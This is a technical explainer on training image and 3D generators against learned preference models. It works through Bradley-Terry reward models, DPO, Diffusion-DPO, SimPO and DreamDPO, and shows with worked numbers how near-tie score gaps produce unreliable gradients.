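# Training a generator on win-lose pairs from a learned preference model: unstable gradients at near ties and the losses that respond

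## What does it mean to train a generator against a learned preference model?

Preference-based training improves a program that produces text, images or 3D objects, called the *generator*, when nobody can write down a formula for a good result. People struggle to put a number on the quality of a picture, but they can usually tell which of two pictures they like better. Researchers collect many such judgements, fit a *preference model* that predicts them, and then adjust the generator until its output scores better under that model. A preference model that gives each sample its own score is called a *reward model*.

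In one widely used scheme, the generator produces two samples for the same prompt, the preference model ranks them, and the update moves the generator towards the higher-ranked one (the *win sample*) and away from the other (the *lose sample*). The gradients can become unstable when the two samples score almost the same. The reason depends on where the scores come from and, for images and 3D objects, on how a diffusion model turns a sample into a direction of change.

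### Where the scores come from

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcomes of paired contests. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*; sports analysts and psychologists used it long before machine learning did. Each contestant $i$ has a utility $u_i$, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is

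$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(u_i - u_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}.$$

Equal utilities give an even chance. A lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 about 95 per cent.

A reward model is a neural network $r(x, y)$ that computes a utility score for sample $x$ given prompt $y$. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x_{\text{win}}, y) - r(x_{\text{lose}}, y))$ over all the human comparisons. Each step raises the score of the sample that people chose and lowers the score of the one they rejected, most strongly on pairs that the network currently ranks incorrectly.

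In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each sample is compared with only one other, once. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models, where 130 models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. One comparison is too few to estimate a separate utility for each sample, so the network has to generalise from features that samples share, and its scores are predictions that carry some error.

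The formula also assumes that a single set of scores can account for people's preferences. If people choose A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, Bradley-Terry implies that they choose A over C about 77.8 per cent of the time. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give this example in *Preference learning made easy*. Real preferences may not follow this pattern. They can even be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, and Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce circular preferences.

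Even where the assumptions hold, the scores come in arbitrary units. Only score differences enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and zero has no special meaning. The comparisons don't fix the size of a unit either. The formula may divide the score difference by a temperature, which sets how decisive the choices are. If it does, multiplying the scores and the temperature by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) has to add a constraint on the reward weights to remove this ambiguity. Developers often set the temperature to one by convention, but not every scorer follows that convention. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that score comparisons are meaningful only between items connected by similar training comparisons, so a model trained on comparisons between poems gives no sound basis for comparing a poem with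 a piece of code.

*DreamDPO* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a method for making 3D objects from text, shows how much the units of preference scores vary. On ImageReward, a reward model for images, all fourteen methods compared have negative average scores, from −2.24 for the weakest to −0.35 for DreamDPO. These scores rank the methods but don't show whether any of them is good. Another experiment replaces the reward model with a vision-language model, asks it yes-or-no questions about the prompt, and counts the "yes" answers, so the smallest possible difference is one answer. The *score gap* is the win sample's score minus the lose sample's, and a gap of 0.01 can't be interpreted without knowing which scorer produced it.

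### Three ways to use a preference model

The most direct option is to differentiate through the score. A reward model is a neural network, so one can compute how its score would change with each pixel, carry that derivative back through the generator, and adjust the generator's weights to raise the score. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method uses samples efficiently and avoids the randomness of reinforcement-learning estimates, but has problems with memory and gradient stability. A modern image generator builds a picture in many steps, and at current model sizes, storing the intermediate values of every step takes more memory than is available. Each step also multiplies the gradient by another matrix of derivatives, which can make it grow or shrink exponentially as it travels back to the early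 steps. Practical versions therefore backpropagate through only part of the process. ReFL, for example, keeps a single late step differentiable and evaluates the reward on a one-step guess at the finished picture.

Reinforcement learning needs no derivative of the score. The generator draws samples, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring samples more probable. Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *FestDPO*, a method for fine-tuning fast image generators, give the standard objective, which is to maximise

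$$\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference generator, usually a copy from before this training, and the KL divergence measures how far the two have drifted apart. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalised. Without the penalty, maximising the reward tends to produce samples that the reward model overrates. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists further drawbacks: every update requires fresh samples from the current generator, the developer has to train and host several large models, and the process is unstable.

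Both of these uses are *pointwise*, meaning that they try to raise the reward model's score for a single sample. A *pairwise* use keeps only the order of two samples. The best-known pairwise method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It turns the objective above into a loss on win-lose pairs, with a gradient that makes the win sample more likely and the lose sample less likely. In its original form, DPO learns from pairs that people have already labelled and has no reward model. Methods that generate their pairs during training use a preference model to rank the samples, because people can't practically label new samples thousands of times in the middle of a run.

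*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, reviewed ten frontier technical reports from April 2025 to April 2026 and found that large developers of image generators had settled on combining DPO and GRPO in the last training stage. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that scores a group of samples for each prompt and compares them with one another.

### The case for ranking

A reward model that ranks every pair of samples correctly can be used to choose the best sample out of a batch, even if it stretches some score differences and shrinks others. Sun and colleagues call this property *order consistency*, meaning that for any two samples $a$ and $b$, the learned difference $\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)$ has the same sign as the true difference $r(a) - r(b)$. Any strictly increasing function of the true score has this property.

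Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on the values of the scores, whereas a ranking depends only on their order. The generator that maximises the objective gives each sample a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Adding a constant to all scores has no effect, because it cancels out. Doubling them has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the arbitrary scale of the scores becomes a training setting that must be tuned. An uneven distortion of the scores, even one that preserves their order, changes the probability of one good sample relative to another, and no choice of $\beta$ can correct this.

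Zhou and colleagues justify DreamDPO in the same way. An earlier text-to-3D method, DreamReward, pushes the object towards a high pointwise score, so it needs a reward model that judges absolute quality accurately. They argue that ranking needs "only distinguishable scores". It also widens the choice of ranker, since a general vision-language model can often identify which of two pictures shows the right number of objects, even if its score for either picture alone would be unreliable. Zhang and Ranganath reach a related view from theory, proving that pairwise data alone support evaluating a generator only by some form of win rate against a competitor. The average reward is a form of win rate only if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds.

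This is a good argument, but it depends heavily on the word "distinguishable". The ranking of a pair is the same whether the scores differ by 3 or 0.003, so a method that uses only the order discards the one quantity that could separate a clear win from a near tie. The order is also least reliable for near ties. Sun and colleagues assume, with some support from psychology, that an annotator's chance of labelling a pair correctly starts at one half and rises as the true difference grows.

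### Diffusion models and score distillation

In DreamDPO and the work it builds on, the direction of each update comes from a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from images. Its training takes a clean image $x$, draws random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon.$$

The timestep $t$ controls the mixture, from almost pure image to almost pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\phi(x_t; y, t)$ receives the noisy image, the text prompt $y$ and the timestep, and learns to predict $\epsilon$ with the smallest squared error. A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the picture underneath, because one can subtract it:

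$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\, \epsilon_\phi(x_t; y, t)}{\alpha_t}.$$

This one-step estimate is close to the original when $x_t$ contains little noise, but with a lot of noise it approximates the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$, which tends to be blurry. A sampler therefore makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually over many steps.

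Left alone, the network responds to the prompt rather weakly. The usual remedy is to run it twice, with the prompt and without, and to exaggerate the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\phi(x_t; \varnothing, t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\phi(x_t; y, t) - \epsilon_\phi(x_t; \varnothing, t)\big).$$

The factor $s$ is the *guidance scale*. At $s = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Larger values increase fidelity but reduce variety.

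*Score distillation* puts this machinery to a different use. Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, wanted 3D objects from text at a time when no large collection of captioned 3D data existed, and they got them from a diffusion model that had only ever trained on images. Their scene is a neural radiance field, a small network that gives the density and colour at every point in space, with parameters $\theta$. The procedure renders the scene from a random camera to get an image $x$, adds noise, runs the diffusion model, and compares the predicted noise with the noise it actually added. That difference is the *noise residual*. The gradient for the scene is

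$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SDS}} = \mathbb{E}_{t, \epsilon}\left[ w(t)\, \big(\hat\epsilon - \epsilon\big)\, \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta} \right],$$

a weight that depends on the timestep, times the noise residual, times the derivative of the rendering with respect to the scene's parameters.

Substituting the mixing formula into the formula for the clean estimate, with the guided prediction $\hat\epsilon$ in place of the plain one, gives $\hat\epsilon - \epsilon = (\alpha_t / \sigma_t)(x - \hat x_0)$. The residual is the rendering minus the diffusion model's estimate of the clean picture, times a positive number. Gradient descent subtracts the residual, so the rendering moves towards the clean estimate. The last factor in the gradient converts that change in pixels into changes to the scene.

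The formula deliberately omits one factor of the diffusion loss's true gradient, the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input. Poole and colleagues found that this derivative took a lot of compute and behaved badly at low noise, and they got better results without it. They then showed that what remains is the exact gradient of a different loss, a weighted KL divergence. They also observed that the predicted noise alone varies a great deal from draw to draw, and that subtracting the added noise steadies the update.

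In *Rethinking Score Distillation as a Bridge Between Image Distributions*, McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2024) report that score distillation works best at guidance scales around 100, where the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt dominates the gradient. They attribute the typical faults of the results, garish colours and over-smooth surfaces, to this dominance.

### What changes during training

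The word "generator" can refer to a single 3D scene or to a whole network. In text-to-3D work of this kind, the diffusion model stays frozen and training changes one scene for one prompt, so each new prompt needs a new run. Zhou and colleagues report about two hours per object on a single graphics card. Fine-tuning a language or image model instead changes the weights of a network that will later be used on new prompts. Lee and colleagues, for example, fine-tune two fast image generators on Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of real users' choices between images, and then test them on prompts from outside the training data. A run of bad updates in the 3D case spoils one object, which the user can throw away, but in a fine-tuned network it damages weights that every user shares.

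The pairs also come from different sources. Pick-a-Pic holds finished images that people compared, while DreamDPO makes each pair during training. DreamDPO renders the scene once, adds two different draws of noise to that rendering, and uses the diffusion model to produce a one-step clean estimate from each. A reward model then ranks the two estimates.

### A clear win and a near tie

Suppose a generator produces two samples for the prompt "a mug filled with steaming coffee". A reward model gives 1.2 to the sample showing a full mug and −0.8 to the one showing an empty mug. The reward model follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the temperature at one, so the score gap of 2 corresponds to an 88 per cent chance that a person would prefer the full mug. It makes sense to push the generator towards the full mug and away from the empty one.

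Now let both mugs be full, with scores of 1.21 and 1.20. The formula gives the winner a probability of 50.2 per cent. If the reward model's error on such a pair is around 0.1, the order could as easily have been reversed, and the pair is a *near tie*. A loss that uses only the ranking still pulls the generator towards the winner and pushes it away from the loser, even though the loser is also a good mug of coffee and a slightly different error in the scores would have swapped the two.

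Two noisy copies of a single rendering can easily receive nearly equal scores. Zhou and colleagues found that the samples in their pairs were sometimes so similar that this happened, and reported that pushing the lose sample away then produced "chaotic gradients". They changed their loss to remove that push when the score gap falls below a threshold.

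## How does a win-lose pair become a gradient?

DreamDPO's pull and push come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), by way of two later methods. Diffusion-DPO adapted DPO's formula to diffusion models, and SimPO removed the reference generator. The score gap is already missing from DPO's original formula.

### The DPO loss

The derivation starts from the generator that maximises the KL-penalised objective, here called $\pi^*$. With the constant of proportionality written out, its probabilities are

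$$\pi^*(x \mid y) = \frac{1}{Z(y)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(y)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(x \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid y)} + \beta \log Z(y).$$

Anyone with the best generator, $\pi^*$, could therefore recover a sample's reward by comparing its probabilities under $\pi^*$ and the reference, if they also knew $Z(y)$. Nobody can compute $Z(y)$, because it is a sum over every sample that the generator could produce for the prompt. But the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both samples answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(y)$, which cancels. Lee and colleagues derive DPO this way, as does RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*.

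DPO then puts the generator under training, $\pi$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$. The *implicit margin* of a pair is

$$m = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi(x_{\text{win}} \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{win}} \mid y)} - \log \frac{\pi(x_{\text{lose}} \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{lose}} \mid y)} \right],$$

and the loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$. A reward model trains on the same loss, with the difference between its two scores in place of $m$. In DPO, the generator's own log-likelihood ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, take the place of those scores.

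### The gradient, with numbers

The derivative of $-\log \sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference stays frozen, so when the generator's weights change, only the two $\log \pi$ terms in $m$ change with them. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[ \nabla \log \pi(x_{\text{win}} \mid y) - \nabla \log \pi(x_{\text{lose}} \mid y) \big].$$

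Gradient descent moves against this vector, so the first term in the brackets makes the win sample more likely (the pull) and the second makes the lose sample less likely (the push). The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ multiplies both terms, so DPO can't weaken the push on a doubtful pair without also weakening the pull.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has raised the log-likelihood of the win sample by 2 relative to the reference and lowered that of the lose sample by 3. The win sample is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference, and the lose sample about a twentieth as likely. The implicit margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the weight $\sigma(-0.5)$ is 0.378. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.0378, which scales both the gradient term that raises the win sample's log-likelihood and the term that lowers the lose sample's.

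At the start of training, the generator is usually a copy of the reference, so both log-ratios are zero, $m = 0$, and the weight is 0.5. If training moves the pair the wrong way, to $m = -0.5$, the weight rises to 0.622. At $m = 5$, it is below 0.007. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the generator has in the wrong order relative to the reference, and very little to pairs that it has already separated widely.

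### Where the score gap went

A person or a preference model affects this gradient only by choosing which sample is the "win", so the preference model's scores do not appear in it.

In the coffee mug example, the full mug beat the empty one by a score gap of 2, while the two full mugs differed by 0.01. On the first training step both pairs have $m = 0$, so both get a weight of 0.5. Later their weights differ only if the generator's likelihoods for the two pairs have moved by different amounts. Pairs with the same implicit margin get the same weight, whatever their score gaps.

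The derivation began by equating a pair's implicit margin $m$ with its true difference in reward, which is correct for the ideal generator $\pi^*$. During training, however, $m$ measures how far the generator has already moved on that pair, so it can be large for a near tie and zero for a clear win.

DPO was designed for labels from people, and people disagree about near ties. This disagreement brings some of the lost information back. Suppose that people choose sample $a$ over sample $b$ with probability $p$, and that the training data contain many such comparisons. With $m$ now measured as $a$ minus $b$, the average gradient is

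$$-\beta\, \big(p - \sigma(m)\big)\, \big[ \nabla \log \pi(a \mid y) - \nabla \log \pi(b \mid y) \big].$$

At $m = 0$, the factor $p - \sigma(m)$ is 0.38 for the full mug against the empty one, and about 0.0025 for the two full mugs. The near tie has almost no effect on average, because labels in opposite directions nearly cancel. The average gradient is zero when $\sigma(m) = p$, where the implicit margin matches the true reward difference.

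A learned preference model usually picks the same winner every time it compares the same pair. In that case $p$ is 1, whether the score gap is 2 or 0.01. Both pairs of mugs then start with a factor of 0.5, and no finite margin brings the gradient to zero. Human labels don't fully solve the problem either, because most datasets compare each pair only once, so the cancellation has to happen across similar pairs.

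### Diffusion-DPO: errors in place of likelihoods

A language model can compute $\log \pi(x \mid y)$ directly by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens. A diffusion model can't compute it directly, because the probability of a finished picture is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences of noisy intermediate pictures that could have led to it.

Wallace and colleagues published a way around this in 2024 under the name Diffusion-DPO. As Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, the method applies the DPO objective to whole denoising paths, and it approximates those paths by adding noise to the finished pictures. Each denoising step follows a Gaussian distribution, whose log-density is a constant minus a scaled squared distance. The log-likelihoods therefore turn into squared errors.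 Write

$$e_\phi(x) = \big\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\phi(x_t; y, t) \big\|^2$$

for the network's error in predicting the noise $\epsilon$ that training added to picture $x$. A small error plays the part of a high likelihood. The implicit margin becomes

$$m = -\beta\, \Big[ \big( e_\phi(x_{\text{win}}) - e_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{win}}) \big) - \big( e_\phi(x_{\text{lose}}) - e_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{lose}}) \big) \Big],$$

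and the loss is still $-\log \sigma(m)$, averaged over timesteps and noise draws. Its gradient with respect to the network's weights $\phi$ is

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = \beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[ \nabla_\phi e_\phi(x_{\text{win}}) - \nabla_\phi e_\phi(x_{\text{lose}}) \big].$$

A descent step makes the network better at removing noise from the win picture and worse at removing it from the lose picture. Each error gradient is twice the noise residual, $\epsilon_\phi - \epsilon$, multiplied by the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights. Score distillation uses the same residual, which is why later work could apply DPO to 3D scenes.

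The constant $\beta$ has a different meaning here because it multiplies differences between squared errors. Suppose the network's error on the win picture has fallen from the reference's 0.30 to 0.28, and its error on the lose picture has risen from 0.30 to 0.31. The bracket is then −0.03. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin would be 0.003 and the weight would stay very close to one half. Reaching the earlier example's margin of 0.5 would take a $\beta$ of about 17.

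Kim and colleagues object to the way Diffusion-DPO approximates the denoising path. Adding noise to a finished picture doesn't retrace the steps the network takes to make one, so the training targets are only roughly right for those steps. Their method keeps the form of the loss but changes the targets. In one version, they fine-tune one copy of the network on win pictures and another on lose pictures, and use the two copies' predictions in place of the random noise. The other version needs no preference data, because a frozen network supplies the win target from the original prompt and the lose target from a deliberately degraded prompt. In controlled comparisons, they found that these targets improved both prompt matching and aesthetic quality over the ones from added noise.

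Fast generators, which produce a picture in one or a few steps, are harder to train this way because they often provide neither a likelihood nor a denoising path with computable step probabilities. Lee and colleagues instead estimate the likelihood from samples. They draw a batch of pictures from the generator and another from the reference, and measure how densely each batch clusters around the win picture and around the lose picture. They measure distance between features from a pretrained image encoder because pixel distance is a poor guide to content. They prove that, under standard conditions, the resulting loss converges to the DPO loss as the number of samples grows.

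Lee and colleagues tested the method on a one-dimensional problem where they knew the true reward and could compute the ideal distribution. They labelled the pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, and four kinds of generator all ended within a KL divergence of about 0.003 from the ideal. To get that close, a generator has to learn how much better one sample is than another, even though each label records only which one won. This fits the averaging argument above, since the frequencies of the labels can reflect the sizes of the rewards if the labels vary according to the Bradley-Terry model.

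### SimPO: no reference

DPO has to keep a second copy of the generator in memory and run it on every sample. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference and took the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward. Their loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\beta}{|x_{\text{win}}|} \log \pi(x_{\text{win}} \mid y) - \frac{\beta}{|x_{\text{lose}}|} \log \pi(x_{\text{lose}} \mid y) - \gamma \right),$$

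where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin, the lead that the win sample should reach.

Averaging log-probability over tokens changes which pairs count as correctly ordered. Suppose the win response has 100 tokens and a total log-probability of −120, and the lose response has 200 tokens and a total of −200. The win response is more likely in total, but its average of −1.2 per token is lower than the lose response's −1.0. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the implicit margin is −0.4, and the weight on the update is $\sigma(1 + 0.4)$, or about 0.80.

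The developer sets one target margin, $\gamma$, for all pairs, so the loss still doesn't account for the score gap. It requires the same lead for a near tie as for a clear win.

Removing the reference saves memory, but it also changes the weight a pair receives. In the first worked example, log-ratios of +2 and −3 gave a margin of 0.5. Suppose the reference gave the lose sample a log-likelihood 10 higher than the win sample's. Training has reduced that gap to 5, so the generator still makes the lose sample about 148 times as likely as the win sample. DPO nevertheless computes a positive margin and reduces the weight to 0.378. Without the reference terms, the margin would be −0.5 and the weight 0.622.

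*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this weakness and proposes a compromise, HyPO, which ignores the reference on pairs where the reference favours the lose sample and uses ordinary DPO on the rest. The reason to keep a reference is that it stabilises training by holding the generator close to a model that already works.

### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

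The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* found that DPO is still used for large image generators. Diffusion-DPO and SimPO matter here mainly because DreamDPO's formula comes from them. Much of the newer research changes one part of DPO at a time. HyPO changes when the reference applies, Kim and colleagues change the targets, and Lee and colleagues change how to estimate the likelihood.

Another line of work compares pictures at intermediate denoising steps, whereas Diffusion-DPO compares only finished ones. In *A Gradient Guidance Perspective on Stepwise Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models*, Tee, Yoon and colleagues (2025) credit this stepwise approach with producing more attractive images with much less computation. They analyse it as a form of gradient guidance, in which the preference steers the denoising process.

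Lee and colleagues compare their method with PSO and DrPO, two preference methods that can train fast image generators. On prompts from three collections, their method had higher win rates against the original generators than either baseline. They determined wins with two learned models, PickScore and an aesthetic scorer, though human raters also preferred their method's images.

### DreamDPO's starting gradient

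Diffusion-DPO trains the network on fixed pictures, whereas DreamDPO freezes the network and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a 3D scene, which changes the picture rendered from it. DreamDPO creates its win and lose samples by adding two different draws of noise, $\epsilon^{\text{win}}$ and $\epsilon^{\text{lose}}$, to the same rendering $x$.

Zhou and colleagues describe their loss as a reformulation of SimPO, but it is easier to reach from Diffusion-DPO. Delete the reference errors from the implicit margin, which leaves $m = -\beta\,[e_\phi(x_{\text{win}}) - e_\phi(x_{\text{lose}})]$. Then delete the logistic function and minimise $-m$ directly. Put a timestep weight $w(t)$ in place of $\beta$, and the result is

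$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Reward}} = \mathbb{E}_t \Big[ w(t) \Big( \big\| \epsilon^{\text{win}} - \epsilon_\phi(x_t^{\text{win}}; y, t) \big\|^2 - \big\| \epsilon^{\text{lose}} - \epsilon_\phi(x_t^{\text{lose}}; y, t) \big\|^2 \Big) \Big].$$

Zhou and colleagues follow SimPO in omitting the reference model. They don't use its target margin, and its average over tokens has no counterpart in an image.

At the start of training, when $m$ is small, $-\log \sigma(m)$ is approximately $\log 2 - m/2$. Deleting the logistic function makes the loss linear in $m$, so the gradient is nearly the same as DPO's, up to a constant factor. When $m$ is large, DPO's weight falls towards zero, but DreamDPO's stays constant.

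The DreamDPO preprint mistakenly puts a minus sign in front of this whole loss in its equation 4. Zhou and colleagues want a loss in which "preferred images have low losses", but with the extra minus, an accurate noise prediction on the win sample would raise the loss. Descent on the printed formula would therefore push the scene away from the winner and towards the loser. The gradient in their equation 5 and the update in their pseudo-code both match the version without the minus.

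To get from the loss to the gradient, follow one squared error back to the scene. The noisy picture is $x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$, so

$$\nabla_\theta \big\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\phi(x_t; y, t) \big\|^2 = 2\alpha_t\, \big( \epsilon_\phi(x_t; y, t) - \epsilon \big)\, \frac{\partial \epsilon_\phi}{\partial x_t}\, \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}.$$

The factor $\partial \epsilon_\phi / \partial x_t$, known as the U-Net Jacobian after the usual architecture of the network, is the one that Poole and colleagues left out of score distillation, and Zhou and colleagues omit it too. The weight $w(t)$ can absorb the number $2\alpha_t$. Doing this for both samples and subtracting gives

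$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{Reward}} = \mathbb{E}_t \left[ w(t) \Big( \big( \epsilon_\phi(x_t^{\text{win}}; y, t) - \epsilon^{\text{win}} \big) - \big( \epsilon_\phi(x_t^{\text{lose}}; y, t) - \epsilon^{\text{lose}} \big) \Big) \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta} \right].$$

This gradient is the win sample's noise residual minus the lose sample's, backpropagated to the scene. The preprint's equation 5 also misplaces a pair of brackets. Read literally, it applies the timestep weight only to the win residual and the scene derivative only to the lose residual. The pseudo-code applies both factors to the difference, as this report does.

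Zhou and colleagues call DreamDPO free of a reference model, and it uses no second network. But the noise it subtracts from each prediction can be read as its reference, under a definition from *Preference Score Distillation* (Leng, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a later text-to-3D method. That definition takes the reference to be the distribution of noisy pictures produced by adding noise to the current rendering. The gradient of that distribution's log-density at a noisy picture is $-\epsilon/\sigma_t$, and the diffusion model's is approximately $-\epsilon_\phi/\sigma_t$. The gradient of the log-likelihood ratio is therefore approximately $-(\epsilon_\phi - \epsilon)/\sigma_t$, which is the noise residual times a negative number.

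Leng and colleagues drop the added noise from their preference term, arguing that it is an inaccurate reference early in a run because renderings then look unlike natural images. They cite DreamDPO as the precedent, although DreamDPO's starting gradient contains both noise terms. They also put a weight based on the score gap back into the update.

One more substitution shows what the starting gradient does to a picture. A noise residual equals $(\alpha_t/\sigma_t)(x - \hat x_0)$, where $\hat x_0$ is the diffusion model's one-step estimate of the clean picture. Both samples come from the same rendering $x$, so $x$ cancels in the subtraction:

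$$\big( \epsilon_\phi^{\text{win}} - \epsilon^{\text{win}} \big) - \big( \epsilon_\phi^{\text{lose}} - \epsilon^{\text{lose}} \big) = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t} \big( \hat x_0^{\text{lose}} - \hat x_0^{\text{win}} \big).$$

Ordinary score distillation moves the rendering towards a clean estimate. DreamDPO's starting gradient instead moves it in the direction from the lose estimate to the win estimate, regardless of where the rendering is. The length of the step depends on how much the two estimates differ in pixels. Two estimates can differ in thousands of pixels and still score within 0.001 of each other, and the step is then as long as for a clear win with the same pixel difference. Zhou and colleagues found that this gradient failed to produce realistic results.

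## How much does a small score gap say about which sample is better?

The benefit of a full-sized step on a near tie depends on how often the preference model ranks such pairs correctly. If it is right only slightly more than half the time, most of these steps cancel one another.

A learned scorer's ranking of a close pair is open to doubt for two reasons. People may disagree about which sample is better, in which case even a perfect scorer would predict a nearly even split. The scorer may also have the scores wrong. For example, the two full coffee mugs scored only 0.01 apart. If the error in that gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and we know nothing else about the mugs, the higher-scoring mug has about a 54 per cent chance of also having the higher true score.

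### From a gap to a probability

If a scorer's units match the Bradley-Terry formula with a temperature of one, the logistic function converts a score gap into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring sample. The last column below shows how many more people would agree with the ranking than disagree if a different person judged each of 1,000 pairs.

| Score gap | Chance that a person prefers the win sample | Agreements minus disagreements per 1,000 pairs |
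|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 245 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 462 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 762 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 905 |

At a score gap of 0.1, 525 out of 1,000 people agree with the ranking. A poll on a single pair would need about 1,080 voters for its majority to have a 95 per cent chance of matching the ranking. At a gap of 1, it would need eleven.

The conversion also assumes that people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. If they don't, a small gap can favor the wrong sample even with unlimited data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that Bradley-Terry training then ranks samples by their Borda score, the chance that a person prefers the sample to a randomly drawn rival. A sample with a high Borda score can still lose a particular head-to-head comparison.

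Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three pictures A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Then 60 per cent prefer A to B. But everyone prefers B to C, while only 60 per cent prefer A to C, so B does better on average. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these preferences puts B about 0.3 above A and predicts that 58 per cent of people will choose B over A, when only 40 per cent do.

### What 0.001 means on HPSv2

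DreamDPO uses HPSv2 as its default scorer and changes the form of its loss when the score gap falls below 0.001. HPSv2 is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a network that turns pictures and texts into vectors so that matching ones point in similar directions. HPSv2's score is the dot product of the picture and prompt vectors. CLIP-style models multiply such scores by a learned factor, typically about 100, before turning them into probabilities, but HPSv2's scoring function omits this multiplication.

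If the factor is 100, a gap of 0.001 becomes 0.1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, which corresponds to a 52.5 per cent probability that the higher-scoring sample is preferred. A pair just above DreamDPO's threshold therefore gets the full push at little better than even odds. A threshold of about 0.011 would be needed to require a probability of 75 per cent. If DreamDPO multiplied its scores by 100 before it applied the threshold, 0.001 would correspond to only 50.025 per cent, and very few pairs would fall below it.

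The public leaderboard in the documentation for *HPS v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) lists average scores for 22 image generators, multiplied by 100. The averages run from 23.55 to 27.86, and the top five are within 0.19 of one another. DreamDPO's threshold is 0.1 on this scale. Version 2.1 of the scorer, which had better training data, has the same five generators at the top but in a different order, with Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 dropping from first to fifth. GLIDE comes last in both versions. The two versions thus give the same order for a large difference but not for small ones, even after averaging over many prompts.

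Under version 2.1, the averages run from 14.51 to 31.34, a range nearly four times as wide as the earlier version's. Wu and colleagues warn that scores from the two versions are not comparable, so a threshold chosen for one has no clear meaning for the other.

### Accuracy on easy and hard pairs

A probability converted from a score gap is only the scorer's prediction, so it needs to be tested against human choices, ideally grouped by how strongly people preferred one sample. Benchmarks for image scorers usually report a single accuracy for all pairs, but comparing accuracy across test sets gives some idea of how scorers perform on harder pairs.

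On its original test set, HPSv2 picked the image that people preferred 83.3 per cent of the time. On a second test set, with images from ten better generators, its accuracy was 73.2 per cent. The accuracy of a single human annotator also fell, from 78.1 to 65.4 per cent, so the scorer's drop is probably due more to better generators making pairs on which people disagree than to unfamiliar images. If so, a scorer's accuracy on old images overstates its accuracy on the output of a good generator.

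*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several scorers on HPDv3, a newer collection of human choices. HPSv2 picked the image people preferred in 64.7 per cent of pairs. Its successor HPSv3, the strongest image scorer in the comparison on average, reached 76.0 per cent, so it still picked the wrong image in about a quarter of these pairs.

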